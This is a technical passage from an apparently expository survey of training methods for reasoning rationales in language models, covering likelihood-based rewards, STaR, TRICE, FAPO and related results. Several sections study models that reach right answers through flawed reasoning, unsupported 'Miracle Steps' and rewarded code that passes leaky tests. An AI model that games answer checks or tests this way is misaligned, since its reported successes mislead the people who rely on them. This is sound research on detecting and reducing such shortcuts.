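#### A different weight on the answer

The gradient of the single-rationale bound again has two parts:

Σᵣ p(r | x) × [log p(y | x, r) × ∇log p(r | x) + ∇log p(y | x, r)]

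With the log reward, the supervised part has the same weight after every rationale, good or bad. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a rationale that ends with a total of 7 apples when the right answer is 6. The log reward trains the model to write 6 after it anyway, which may teach the model to ignore its own reasoning. The probability reward would give this rationale almost no weight.

The careful and careless rationales show how large the difference can be. Suppose the model has three adjustable logits. One controls whether it chooses the careful rationale over the careless one, and the other two control whether it gives the right answer after each rationale. The table shows the gradient for each logit.

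| Logit | Probability reward | Exact log p(y \| x) | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the careful rationale | 0.168 | 0.271 | 0.361 |
| Right answer after the careful rationale | 0.054 | 0.087 | 0.060 |
| Right answer after the careless rationale | 0.064 | 0.103 | 0.320 |

The first two columns differ only by a factor of 0.62, the pass rate, but the log reward points in a different direction. Its push toward giving the right answer after careless reasoning is about three times as strong as the exact logarithm's, and almost as strong as its own push toward careful reasoning.

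### Results on questions with short answers

*Language Models Are Hidden Reasoners* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presented LaTRO, an early method of this kind. LaTRO samples 16 rationales per question and uses the log reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's rationales. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini from 72.9% to 87.6%, of Mistral-7B from 47.8% to 67.3%, and of Llama-3.1-8B from 76.8% to 80.1%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the gains were below two percentage points.

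LaTRO also beat fine-tuning on human-written rationales for GSM8K by an average of 9.6 points. But Chen and colleagues selected each trained model by its accuracy on the test set, which makes the scores higher than they would be on new questions. They also did not compare the log reward with an answer check. Zhou and colleagues made that comparison in their experiment on 12,000 math problems. LaTRO averaged 55.6% and JEPO 56.4%, two to three points below the answer check.

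Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on two sets of math problems, MATH and the larger DeepScaleR, with 32 rationales per question and a leave-one-out baseline for every reward. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding and with sampling at temperature 1.

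| Accuracy in % | Greedy, indicator | Greedy, probability | Greedy, log | Sampled, indicator | Sampled, probability | Sampled, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 36.8 | 25.8 |

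With greedy decoding, the three rewards did about equally well. With random sampling, the log reward fell 7 to 13 points behind the indicator. The gap under sampling matters for the policy-gradient interpretation, where expected reward is the accuracy of sampled answers. Unlike the log reward, the probability reward measures the same quantity as the indicator in expectation.

The probability reward has lower variance than the indicator, but it did not perform consistently better. It did slightly better with greedy decoding but about the same or slightly worse with sampling. With 32 rationales per question, much of the noise from sampling answers may already average out.

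The log reward did much better on perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability a model gives each token of the reference answer. The lowest possible value is 1. Models trained with the log reward scored between 1.6 and 2.3, compared with 5.9 to 15.3 for the probability reward and 8.3 to 34.9 for the indicator.

The shape of the logarithm explains both results. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the probability reward but 2.3 to the log reward, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. Training with the log reward therefore leads the model to leave some probability on every plausible answer when its rationale may be wrong. Greedy decoding still picks the top answer, but random sampling often picks one of the others.

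In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) found a similar tie with greedy decoding. They trained a Qwen2.5 model on a mixture of math and general questions. The indicator and the log reward both averaged 31.5% on math and science benchmarks, but the log reward did better on general knowledge, 36.4% to 34.6%.

Piao and Park then used the reference answer to assign credit within a rationale. They compared each token's probability when the prompt included the answer with its probability under the original model without the answer. They gave more credit to tokens that the answer made relatively more probable, within limits that kept a good rationale's tokens from being penalized. This raised the averages to 34.0% and 37.0%.

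### Answers that no program can check

A likelihood-based reward needs only a reference answer, so it can also use data such as mathematical proofs and replies to open-ended requests. But using the probability itself as the reward fails on long answers, because the probability of reproducing one word for word is close to zero. Before training, Kwiatkowski and colleagues' Llama model had a perplexity of 3.62 on a set of proofs, which means a typical probability of 0.28 per token. At that rate, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹².

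A rationale that made every token of that proof 10% more probable would multiply the proof's probability by almost 200 million, but the result would still be about 10⁻¹⁰³. With the probability reward, the policy-gradient update would be practically zero. The log reward would rise by 19, a clear signal. The probability reward and the indicator both have the same problem with a short answer if the model initially assigns it almost no probability.

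Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained both models on about 50,000 proofs and, separately, on about 50,000 instructions with mostly long replies. The table compares the rewards with ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone. Rationale length is measured in tokens, including a few formatting tokens.

| | Perplexity before | Probability reward | Log reward | Fine-tuning on answers | Rationale length before | Length with log reward |
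|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 | 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 | 5 |
| Llama, instructions | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 | 14 |
| Qwen, instructions | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 | 17 |

The log reward improved perplexity every time, but only as much as fine-tuning without rationales did. The rationales had shrunk to almost nothing, so the policy-gradient part had little to train, and the method had become ordinary fine-tuning on the answers.

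#### Why the rationales shrink

At the start of training, the models gave the reference answer a higher log-probability after shorter rationales. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think this first led the models to write less. Rationales became shorter at first on both proofs and math problems with short answers, but they recovered their length only on the short-answer problems.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three remedies that kept the rationales long but did not produce a better model. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model lowered performance, as did a penalty for short rationales. The third remedy was to fine-tune the model to write the reference answers after its own rationales before starting reinforcement learning. The resulting model only matched one fine-tuned on the answers. They suggest that a long answer may give the model enough room to reason internally as it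 writes, which would make a separate rationale less useful.

More training may help. Tang and colleagues found that JEPO eventually beat ordinary fine-tuning on long answers, but they trained about ten times as long, with larger batches. Noisy data may also contribute to the shrinkage. When Zhou and colleagues trained with JEPO and LaTRO on their general question set, the rationales almost disappeared and the models did worse than before training. Both methods worked reasonably well on the cleaner math problems.

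#### Rewarding progress on difficult tokens

In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that how the reward combines the answer's token probabilities matters a lot. Their framework, Native Reasoning Training, covers the probability and log rewards as well as several kinds of average. Each of these rewards has a two-part gradient like the one above.

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens. Without a rationale, the model gives 90 easy tokens a probability of 0.99 each and 10 hard tokens a probability of 0.1 each. A good rationale raises the probability of each hard token to 0.5. The table shows how each reward changes.

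| Reward | Without the rationale | With the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0004 |
| Log-probability | −23.9 | −7.8 |
| Arithmetic mean of token probabilities | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Weighted mean, favoring difficult tokens | 0.13 | 0.52 |

The arithmetic mean barely changes with the rationale because easy tokens dominate it, so an empty rationale gets almost as much reward as a good one. The weighted mean gives each token a weight of −log c, where c is its probability without a rationale, so most of the reward depends on the difficult tokens. Wang and colleagues also subtract the reward for an empty rationale and set any negative result to zero, so a rationale gets a reward only if it makes the answer easier to predict.

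They trained three base models on 200,000 questions and answers from a general instruction dataset. The table gives overall scores across nine benchmarks, including math, programming and general knowledge.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Log-probability | 34.1 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Probability | 35.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
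| Arithmetic mean | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| Geometric mean | 37.3 | 47.0 | 54.9 |
| Weighted mean | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

The geometric and weighted means beat fine-tuning on all three models. On GSM8K, the weighted mean brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 76.0%, compared with 29.0% for fine-tuning. The two Llama models' rationales became short and repetitive with the arithmetic mean but stayed long and varied with the geometric and weighted means.

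The probability reward did better here than in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments with long answers. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues divided the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, which can turn tiny differences in probability into a usable signal for the rationale.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured success by how well the model predicted the reference proofs and replies, while Wang and colleagues mostly used benchmarks whose answers a program can check. Neither study measured whether the rationales led the model to write better proofs.

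## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

An answer check and the probability of the reference answer both score a rationale only by the answer that follows it. A false or irrelevant step in a successful rationale therefore gets as much credit as a sound one, even under an exact policy gradient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive only if the designer wanted the reward to reflect valid reasoning.

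Designers usually want the reasoning to be sound as well as the answer correct, since a bad argument that works on one question may fail on the next. How much this matters in practice depends on how many flawed rationales pass the filter and whether further rounds of training remove them.

### Guesses that pass the filter

On the addition task, Zelikman and colleagues found that wrong working almost always led to a wrong sum, so the filter removed it. But on CommonsenseQA, a random guess passes the filter one time in five, and simple heuristics like picking the option closest in meaning to the question reach about 30% accuracy without any reasoning.

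By a rough calculation, lucky guesses could make up a large share of the training set. Before training, GPT-J answered 36.6% of the questions correctly. Suppose it either reasoned soundly and got the answer right or guessed at random among the five options. It would then have reasoned soundly on about 21% of the questions and guessed another 16% correctly, so lucky guesses would make up 43% of the first training set. At the final accuracy of 68.8%, they would make up 11%. If each question had only two options and the model reasoned soundly on 21% of them, about two-thirds of the training set would be lucky guesses.

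Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no questions yield many poor rationales, and they call filtering them out an open problem. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model, reports a similar weakness after reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions alone, but gives no rate.

The STaR paper's appendix lists flawed rationales that ended in right answers. Some restate the question as an argument. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that it would increase knowledge and chose "increased knowledge". Others contain a true but useless statement. When asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs up to its home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree.

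### Spurious programs

Researchers in semantic parsing had met this problem earlier. Guu and colleagues call a program "spurious" if it produces the right result without capturing the meaning of the instruction. For example, if a system is told to move the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue, it might write a program that moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1. The program earns the full reward if the man happens to wear a red shirt and position 1 is the correct place. On average, at least 1,600 programs per example earned the reward, and almost all of them were spurious.

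Training can entrench spurious programs, which reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. If a spurious program is shorter than the correct one, an untrained model tends to find it first because it requires fewer choices. The update then makes the spurious program more probable, so the model is less likely to find the correct one. Even if the search finds both, a spurious program that is 100 times as probable as the correct one gets about 99% of the update. On one training example, a system trained with marginal likelihood and beam search gave 89% of its probability to a single spurious program, which identified a person by position. On test examples, the system referred to people only by position, never by shirt or hat.

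Guu and colleagues tried spreading the weight more evenly over the successful programs. Weighting them equally raised accuracy on the Scene domain from 33.5% to 42.4% but lowered it on Tangrams from 34.3% to 23.5%. Greedy decoding in STaR instead gives one rationale all the weight.

They also explain why training does not always favor spurious programs. If many examples mention a yellow hat, the correct programs all refer to the hat, while the spurious ones refer to a shirt in one example and a position in another. The updates from the correct programs add up, and those from the spurious programs may cancel out. This comparison across examples is essential because a spurious text always passes the check on its own question.

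### When filtering removes wrong steps

Chang and colleagues proved that filtering can remove wrong reasoning steps under certain conditions. In RL-STaR, their model of STaR, a rationale has N steps, and each step has M possible outcomes, one of which is right. A parameter δ measures the language model's accuracy at a step, from 0 for random guessing to 1 for always being right. The right outcome has probability (1 + (M − 1) × δ) / M, and each wrong one has probability (1 − δ) / M.

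The theory assumes that each question has a single correct chain of steps, that each step depends only on the one before it, and that fine-tuning exactly reproduces the proportions in the filtered set.

The simplest case has two steps with two possible outcomes each. The model turns the question into an intermediate result, then turns that into an answer. If δ is 0.2 at both steps, each step is right with probability 0.6, which leaves three possibilities:

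- Both steps are right, with probability 0.36, and so is the answer.
- Exactly one step is wrong, with probability 0.48. The answer is wrong, and the filter removes the rationale.
- Both steps are wrong, with probability 0.16. The second error cancels the first, so the answer is right and the rationale passes.

The pass rate is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Of the rationales that pass, 0.16 / 0.52, or 31%, contain wrong steps, and the other 69% have every step right. A model that reproduces these proportions therefore improves from 60% to 69% accuracy at each step, and δ rises to 0.38. The table continues the calculation.

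| Round | δ at the start | Each step right | Right answers | Survivors with wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 69% | 57% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 84% | 72% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 96% | 93% | 0.2% |

Progress speeds up because each round squares the odds that a step is right. The odds start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, and rise over three rounds to 2.25, 5.1 and then 25.6 to 1.

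#### Longer chains

For any number of steps and outcomes, one round multiplies 1 − δ at a given step by

(1 − product of δ at all the other steps) / (1 + (M − 1) × product of δ at all steps)

If every δ is above zero, this factor is below 1 and every step improves. If exactly one step starts at chance, that step improves in the first round while the others stay the same, and from then on all of them improve. If two or more steps start at chance, the factor is 1 for every step and nothing changes. The answer is evidence about a step only if the rest of the chain carries information from that step to the answer.

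The theorem guarantees improvement, but the improvement may be too slow to be useful. With ten steps, eight outcomes per step and δ equal to 0.2 throughout, the first round lowers each step's error rate by about one part in a million.

When there are more possible outcomes, errors are less likely to cancel, so a smaller share of correct answers comes from wrong reasoning. With two steps, 100 outcomes and δ = 0.2, each step is right only 21% of the time, but only 13% of the correct answers come from reasoning that contains a wrong step.

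The starting model's accuracy on each step also matters. If each step in the two-outcome example were right only 40% of the time, 69% of the solutions kept in the first round would contain two wrong steps. Repeated rounds would then produce a model that always made both errors and always answered correctly. The theorem excludes this case by requiring δ to be at least zero.

#### Tests on small models

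Chang and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini. They erased the models' pretrained weights and trained them on chains with a chosen error rate. They also let the models see only the previous step and choose only among valid outcomes. They used the binary conversion task and a second task, interleaving the digits of two three-digit binary strings, which has 64 possible outcomes per step.

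Accuracy roughly followed the predicted curves but rose faster, and the share of training rationales with wrong steps fell from round to round. GPT-2 still became nearly perfect when it started at chance on the first step, but it fell well short when it started at chance on the first two. Even then, its accuracy rose somewhat, although the theorem predicts no change. Chang and colleagues attribute the extra progress to the models' tendency to produce the most frequent steps in the training set even more often than they appear there, which low-temperature sampling strengthens.

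These tests support the mathematics, but the setup enforced the main assumptions. They do not show that an ordinary pretrained model satisfies them.

### Shortcuts that the filter keeps

The assumption that each step depends only on the previous one is doubtful for a language model, which can always look back at the question. Chang and colleagues analyze a two-step case in which the last step can look back this way. Every rationale kept in the first round ends in the right answer, even if its first step is wrong, so the model learns to give the right answer after a wrong first step too. Its pass rate reaches 1, and later rounds change nothing. With δ at 0.2, 31% of the rationales permanently contain wrong steps. Chang and colleagues argue that the assumption holds approximately for real models because they rely mainly on the last few steps.

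The same limit applies to whole approaches, since exact imitation favors each approach only in proportion to its success rate. Suppose a model uses sound reasoning half the time, which succeeds 90% of the time, and guesses the other half, which succeeds 20% of the time. Sound reasoning makes up 82% of the correct solutions kept for training after one round and 95% after two. If the model instead uses a shortcut that also succeeds 90% of the time in place of guessing, sound reasoning stays at 50%.

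In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a shortcut. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO and an indicator reward, then had four annotators examine cases where the model reached the right answer by flawed reasoning on four math benchmarks.

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
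| Numerical coincidence | Canceling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Writing x = 1003 after confused working, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

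To investigate the Miracle Steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of problems with other flaws.

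Mang and colleagues think the model partly remembers answers from pretraining, though they note the evidence is only correlational. Whatever the source, the model can often get the answer from the question alone, and Chang and colleagues' guarantee fails when it can.

### How common flawed reasoning is

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used Qwen3-32B to look for flawed reasoning behind right answers to math problems. It found flaws in 20% to 40% of the right answers from three models, before any further training. They then trained one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by reinforcement learning with an answer check. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

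This differs from the decline that RL-STaR predicts. One possible reason is that some shortcuts reliably reach the right answer. Another is that an improving model starts to solve harder problems, which adds new flawed rationales. Ding and colleagues found that flaws were most common on problems a model rarely solved, which is consistent with the second explanation.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes a more favorable view. It proposes a version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and concludes that training on answers alone does promote correct reasoning. The two findings are compatible. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 60% while 30% of right answers still have flawed reasoning, right answers with sound reasoning rise from 28% to 42% of all attempts,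 and those with flawed reasoning rise from 12% to 18%.

Right answers reached by flawed reasoning can greatly inflate pass@k when k is large, since one lucky attempt is enough. On AIME 2024, Mang and colleagues' model had a pass@1024 of only 26.7% when they required sound reasoning, about 31 points below its ordinary score. They also tested leading models of the time on 32 problems that their own model had solved only by flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They chose these problems because of their own model's flawed reasoning, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

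All these figures depend on what counts as a flaw and who judges it. Ding and colleagues count a rationale as flawed if any step is invalid, even one the answer does not depend on. They found that smaller judge models flagged trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. Stronger judges seem more dependable. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed well with human experts. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), two models graded 239 right answers to AIME problems on a scale that separates harmless flaws from serious ones, and they agreed on 228.

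A problem similar to spurious programs occurs when models are trained to write code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that 8.8% of the programs rewarded during one training run were false positives, which passed the tests used for the reward but failed a stricter set. An audit found that nearly half of these false positives, or about 4% of all rewarded programs, were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as defective tests. The model received reward because of these gaps in the tests but did not learn to exploit them.

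### Credit for single steps

One way to score a step is by how much it changes the chance of a right answer. In the two-step example with δ at 0.2, that chance is 0.52 at the start, 0.6 after a right first step and 0.4 after a wrong one. A right first step therefore scores 0.6 − 0.52 = +0.08, and a wrong one scores 0.4 − 0.52 = −0.12. The wrong step is penalized even when a second error makes the final answer right.

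Scoring each step by the change in the chance of success removes noise but doesn't change the average gradient. With a baseline of 0.52, ordinary REINFORCE gives a wrong first step a weight of +0.48 in the 40% of cases where the answer turns out right and −0.52 in the other 60%. The average is −0.12, the same as with step scoring. Like the answer check, step scoring cannot detect a shortcut that works every time.

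A program can estimate the chance of success partway through a rationale by generating several new endings. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026), two 30-billion-parameter models continued from 90% of the way through their earlier reasoning. Some continuations of successful attempts failed, and a substantial fraction of the failed attempts had been on track to a right answer. The paper concludes that rewarding whole attempts reinforces many poor tokens and penalizes many good ones. But a failed continuation is ambiguous, because the decisive step may have come in the last tenth of the original attempt.

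#### Judging whether a step is valid

Removing reliable shortcuts requires a reward that depends on the reasoning itself, which changes the objective. Ding and colleagues first tried rewarding the proportion of steps that came before the first error. Performance improved initially and then stalled, because the model learned to skip low-confidence steps.

Their final method, FAPO, scores the whole rationale instead. A right answer gets 1 if its reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and a wrong answer gets −1. FAPO then subtracts the average score for the question to get each answer's weight. If eight attempts include one sound answer, two flawed ones and five wrong ones, the average is −0.5, so the flawed answers get a weight of +0.5. Once five are sound, two flawed and one wrong, the average is +0.5 and the flawed answers get −0.5. The model can therefore use flawed solutions early on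 to progress towards sound ones, and unlearn them later. FAPO lowered the share of flawed answers and beat training that rewards only the final answer at nearly every checkpoint on two AIME competitions and GPQA Diamond. It added less than 20% to the training time.

Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a grading rubric for each problem and trained a smaller model to score rationales from 0 to 10 using that rubric. Using this score as the reward raised the stricter pass@1024 on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 62.6% and cut the number of Miracle Steps from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions. Gemini also judged the final results, which could have favored the model trained on its rubrics, but a comparison with human judgments showed no such bias.

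In formal logic, a program can check parts of a model's reasoning without relying on another model's opinion. *VeriLogic* (2026) separately rewards different lines of reasoning within one response. Each line earns credit for reaching the right verdict and for agreeing with the final answer. A line that claims a proof earns further credit if a program accepts it. The program checks only the verdicts and proofs, so the sentences in between can still be wrong.

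## Finding rationales when the answer is known

A better way to score reasoning helps only if the model writes some good reasoning. On questions with a pass rate near zero, it almost never does, so the filter has almost nothing to keep. However, the training program has the right answer to each of these questions and can use it to search for a rationale.

### Adding the answer to the prompt

The simplest method is rationalization, STaR's second pass. When the model gets a question wrong, the program adds the right answer to the prompt and runs the model again. In one prompt from Zelikman and colleagues, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the option "grocery cart" is marked as correct. For addition problems, the sum appears before the working. If the new rationale ends in the right answer, the program deletes the hint and adds the rationale to the training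 set, as though the model had written it without help.

Zelikman and colleagues write that the hint changes the sampling distribution for rationales from p(r | x) to p(r | x, y), which may be a better distribution to search. They suggest that rationalization could count as an off-policy estimate of the same expected reward, and leave the details to later work.

The hinted model's distribution over rationales can differ from the posterior p(r | x, y), though their notation doesn't show this. The posterior contains the unhinted model's right rationales, in the proportions in which that model writes them. The hinted model is the same network with a different prompt, and it need not write rationales in those proportions. Let h(r) be the probability that the hinted model writes rationale r.

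### The missing weight

To estimate the policy gradient from hinted samples, multiply and divide each term by h(r):

∇J = Σᵣ h(r) × [p(r | x) / h(r)] × R(r) × ∇log p(r | x)

This is an average over hinted rationales, with each correct one given an importance weight of p(r | x) / h(r). The formula is exact if the hinted model gives nonzero probability to every correct rationale the unhinted model could write. STaR omits the weight and counts every surviving rationale equally.

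On question A, greedy decoding picks r1, which is wrong, so STaR would try a hint. Suppose the model writes r1, r2 and r3 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without the hint, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 with it. The correct weights are then 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 for r2 and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for r3. With these weights, the average update is the true gradient, (−0.25, 0.15, 0.10). Without them, it is (−0.45, −0.17, 0.62), which pushes r2 down even though r2 is a right rationale.

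Restoring the weights would also remove most of the benefit of the hint. Suppose the pass rate is 0.001 without the hint and 0.9 with it. The average weight on a correct hinted rationale is then 0.001 / 0.9, or about 0.001. Hinted sampling would produce successes 900 times as often as unhinted sampling, but each would have only 1/900 of the weight on average. The expected update would be the same, and the hint could help only by making it less noisy.

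Omitting the weight changes the objective. If the hinted model matched the posterior exactly, every weight would equal the pass rate p, so omitting it would give the gradient of log p instead of the gradient of p. Rationalization therefore moves the objective for hard questions towards log p, with an error that depends on how far the hinted model is from the posterior.

### What hints added to STaR

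| GPT-J, in % | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA accuracy | 68.8 | 72.5 |
| CommonsenseQA training questions used | 69.7 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| GSM8K training questions used | 25.0 | 28.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, hinted rationales covered only 8.5% of the training questions. The rest of the growth came from questions that the model now solved without hints, which rose from 69.7% to 78.2% of the training questions.

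GSM8K gives much weaker evidence. Hinted rationales covered only 0.5% of the training questions, or about 37 problems. The run with hints solved about eight more test problems, but it also lasted ten rounds longer. When given the answer as a hint, GPT-J reached it on fewer than 1% of the GSM8K questions it had missed, compared with about 39% on CommonsenseQA.

The effect was largest on addition. After one round of training with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%, and the model learned several lengths at once instead of one after another. After 16 rounds its overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without worked steps. When Zelikman and colleagues later added longer sums to the training data, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never trained on.

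The method suits addition because the filter rejects most incorrect working, though it does so less reliably when the prompt contains the answer. On a commonsense question, the model can restate the option it was given, and the filter will accept the result. Hints therefore weaken the filter more on commonsense questions, where it was already weak.

### Keeping one rationale per question

TRICE, the method of Phan and colleagues, also starts from hinted rationales but gradually replaces them with unhinted ones. It stores one rationale for each training question.

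1. **Fill the memory.** For each question, the model writes a rationale from a prompt that states the answer and then asks it to think step by step.
2. **Make a new attempt.** At each training step, the program picks a batch of questions, and the current model writes one new rationale for each, at temperature 1 and without the hint.
3. **Accept or reject.** If the new rationale ends in the right answer, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored one stays.
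4. **Update the model.** The program averages the score functions of the stored rationales and takes one step. It skips questions whose stored rationale is still wrong.

The third step is a case of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a difficult distribution by repeatedly revising a current sample. If the stored rationale is a draw from the posterior, it remains one after this step. With probability p, the new attempt produces a correct rationale, which is also a draw from the posterior and replaces the stored one; otherwise the stored rationale stays. The average update is therefore ∇log p. A hard question contributes even when the new attempt fails, because the update then uses its stored rationale.

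At a pass rate of p, a stored rationale lasts 1/p visits on average, and the probability that the original hinted rationale remains after k visits is (1 − p)ᵏ. At a pass rate of 0.5, this is about 3% after five visits. At 0.01, it is still about a third after 107 visits, the number a full run made to each question on most BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The bias from the hint therefore fades quickly on easy questions and slowly on hard ones. The model also changes between visits, so an old rationale may no longer be typical of the current posterior. Phan and colleagues expect this error to be small when the pass rate is high or the parameters change slowly.

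#### Using the failed attempts

TRICE reduces noise with a control variate, which works like a baseline. It subtracts β times the score function of the new attempt, whether the attempt is right or wrong, where β is the pass rate estimated from the other questions in the batch.

If the new attempt is right, it is also the stored rationale, and its weight falls to 1 − β. If it is wrong, the update raises the probability of the stored rationale with weight 1 and lowers that of the wrong one with weight β. For question A, suppose r2 is in memory, β is 0.5 and the model writes r1. The update is (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) − 0.5 × (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) = (−0.75, 0.85, −0.10).

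Setting β to the pass rate reduces the variance from 0.48 to 0.40 for question A and from 0.47 to 0.27 for question B. The reduction is larger for B because its pass rate is higher.

### Results with PaLM 2-M

Phan and colleagues compared TRICE with STaR and with rejection sampling, which draws four new attempts per question at every step. The last column shows results using the most common answer among 40 samples.

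| Accuracy in % | BIG-Bench Hard, greedy | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on answers only | 70.4 | 19.4 | not tested |
| Training on human rationales | not tested | 58.6 | 73.8 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 | 87.0 |
| TRICE without control variate | 67.8 | 72.8 | 81.5 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 | 82.3 |

Rejection sampling beat TRICE by 3.2 points on GSM8K, although Phan and colleagues list it among the baselines that TRICE outperforms. It needs neither a memory nor hints, and it always samples from the current model. It also ran at a tenth of TRICE's learning rate on GSM8K, because it became unstable at the higher rate, so the two runs differed in more than how they found rationales.

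On BIG-Bench Hard, two of the 27 tasks account for over 40% of TRICE's lead over rejection sampling. On one of them, a yes-or-no task about who is telling the truth, TRICE scored 99% and rejection sampling scored 48%, which is no better than guessing. TRICE without the control variate scored 51%. A method's average score therefore depends partly on whether it finds a workable approach to a few tasks.

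The starting examples also affected the results. The results above come from prompts the model wrote itself. When TRICE started with human-written examples instead, its score rose to 76.7% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 2% to 59% on multistep arithmetic.

The hints did not always help. On GSM8K, filling the memory from a prompt that included the answer slowed training and worsened the final results, so Phan and colleagues left the answer out of the prompt for that dataset. They suspect that a model shown the answer sometimes writes explanations that do not reflect how one would reach it.

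### When a model learns to use the answer

One could train a second model, called a guide, to propose rationales from the question and the answer instead of writing the hinted prompt by hand. Phan and colleagues tried this with reweighted wake-sleep, an existing method. The guide writes several rationales, and the method gives each correct one the importance weight from above, with the guide's probability in place of h(r). It rescales the weights so they add up to 1, then trains both the guide and the main model on the weighted rationales.

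In some runs, the rationales shrank until they were empty. Each rationale's weight is found by dividing the model's probability for each token by the guide's and multiplying these ratios together. Suppose the guide gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the alternative 0.1, while the model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio is 0.89 nine times in ten and 2 the rest of the time. It averages exactly 1, but over many tokens the typical product falls by about 4% per token. A typical 20-token rationale then has a weight of 0.48, and a typical 100-token one has a weight of 0.025. A few long rationales have enormous weights that keep the average at 1, but a small set of samples will usually miss them. Shorter rationales therefore get most of the training, which makes the next ones shorter still.

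Careful initialization and tuning sometimes prevented this, but then the guide wrote almost the same rationale as the unaided model and appended the right answer. On a question about the profit from renovating a house, it calculated 120,000 − 130,000 = −10,000 and then answered 70,000.

Phan and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the guide and the model in one run. It was about 0.61 for all the text before the answer and 42.5 for the answer itself, so the guide had learned almost nothing about reasoning towards a known answer. The unaided model would hardly ever paste the correct answer after reasoning that doesn't lead to it, so importance weighting should give such texts a weight near zero. But after rescaling, a pasted answer can still get a large weight if the other samples are no better. STaR has no weights, so a pasted answer that passes the filter counts as much as a sound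 solution.

### Training a model to sample from the posterior

*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to sample each rationale with probability proportional to a score, instead of seeking the highest score. The score is the probability that the original model writes the rationale followed by the right answer. A sampler that matches these proportions draws from the posterior over rationales given that answer. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because one compute-intensive round of training lets every later sample be drawn with little compute.

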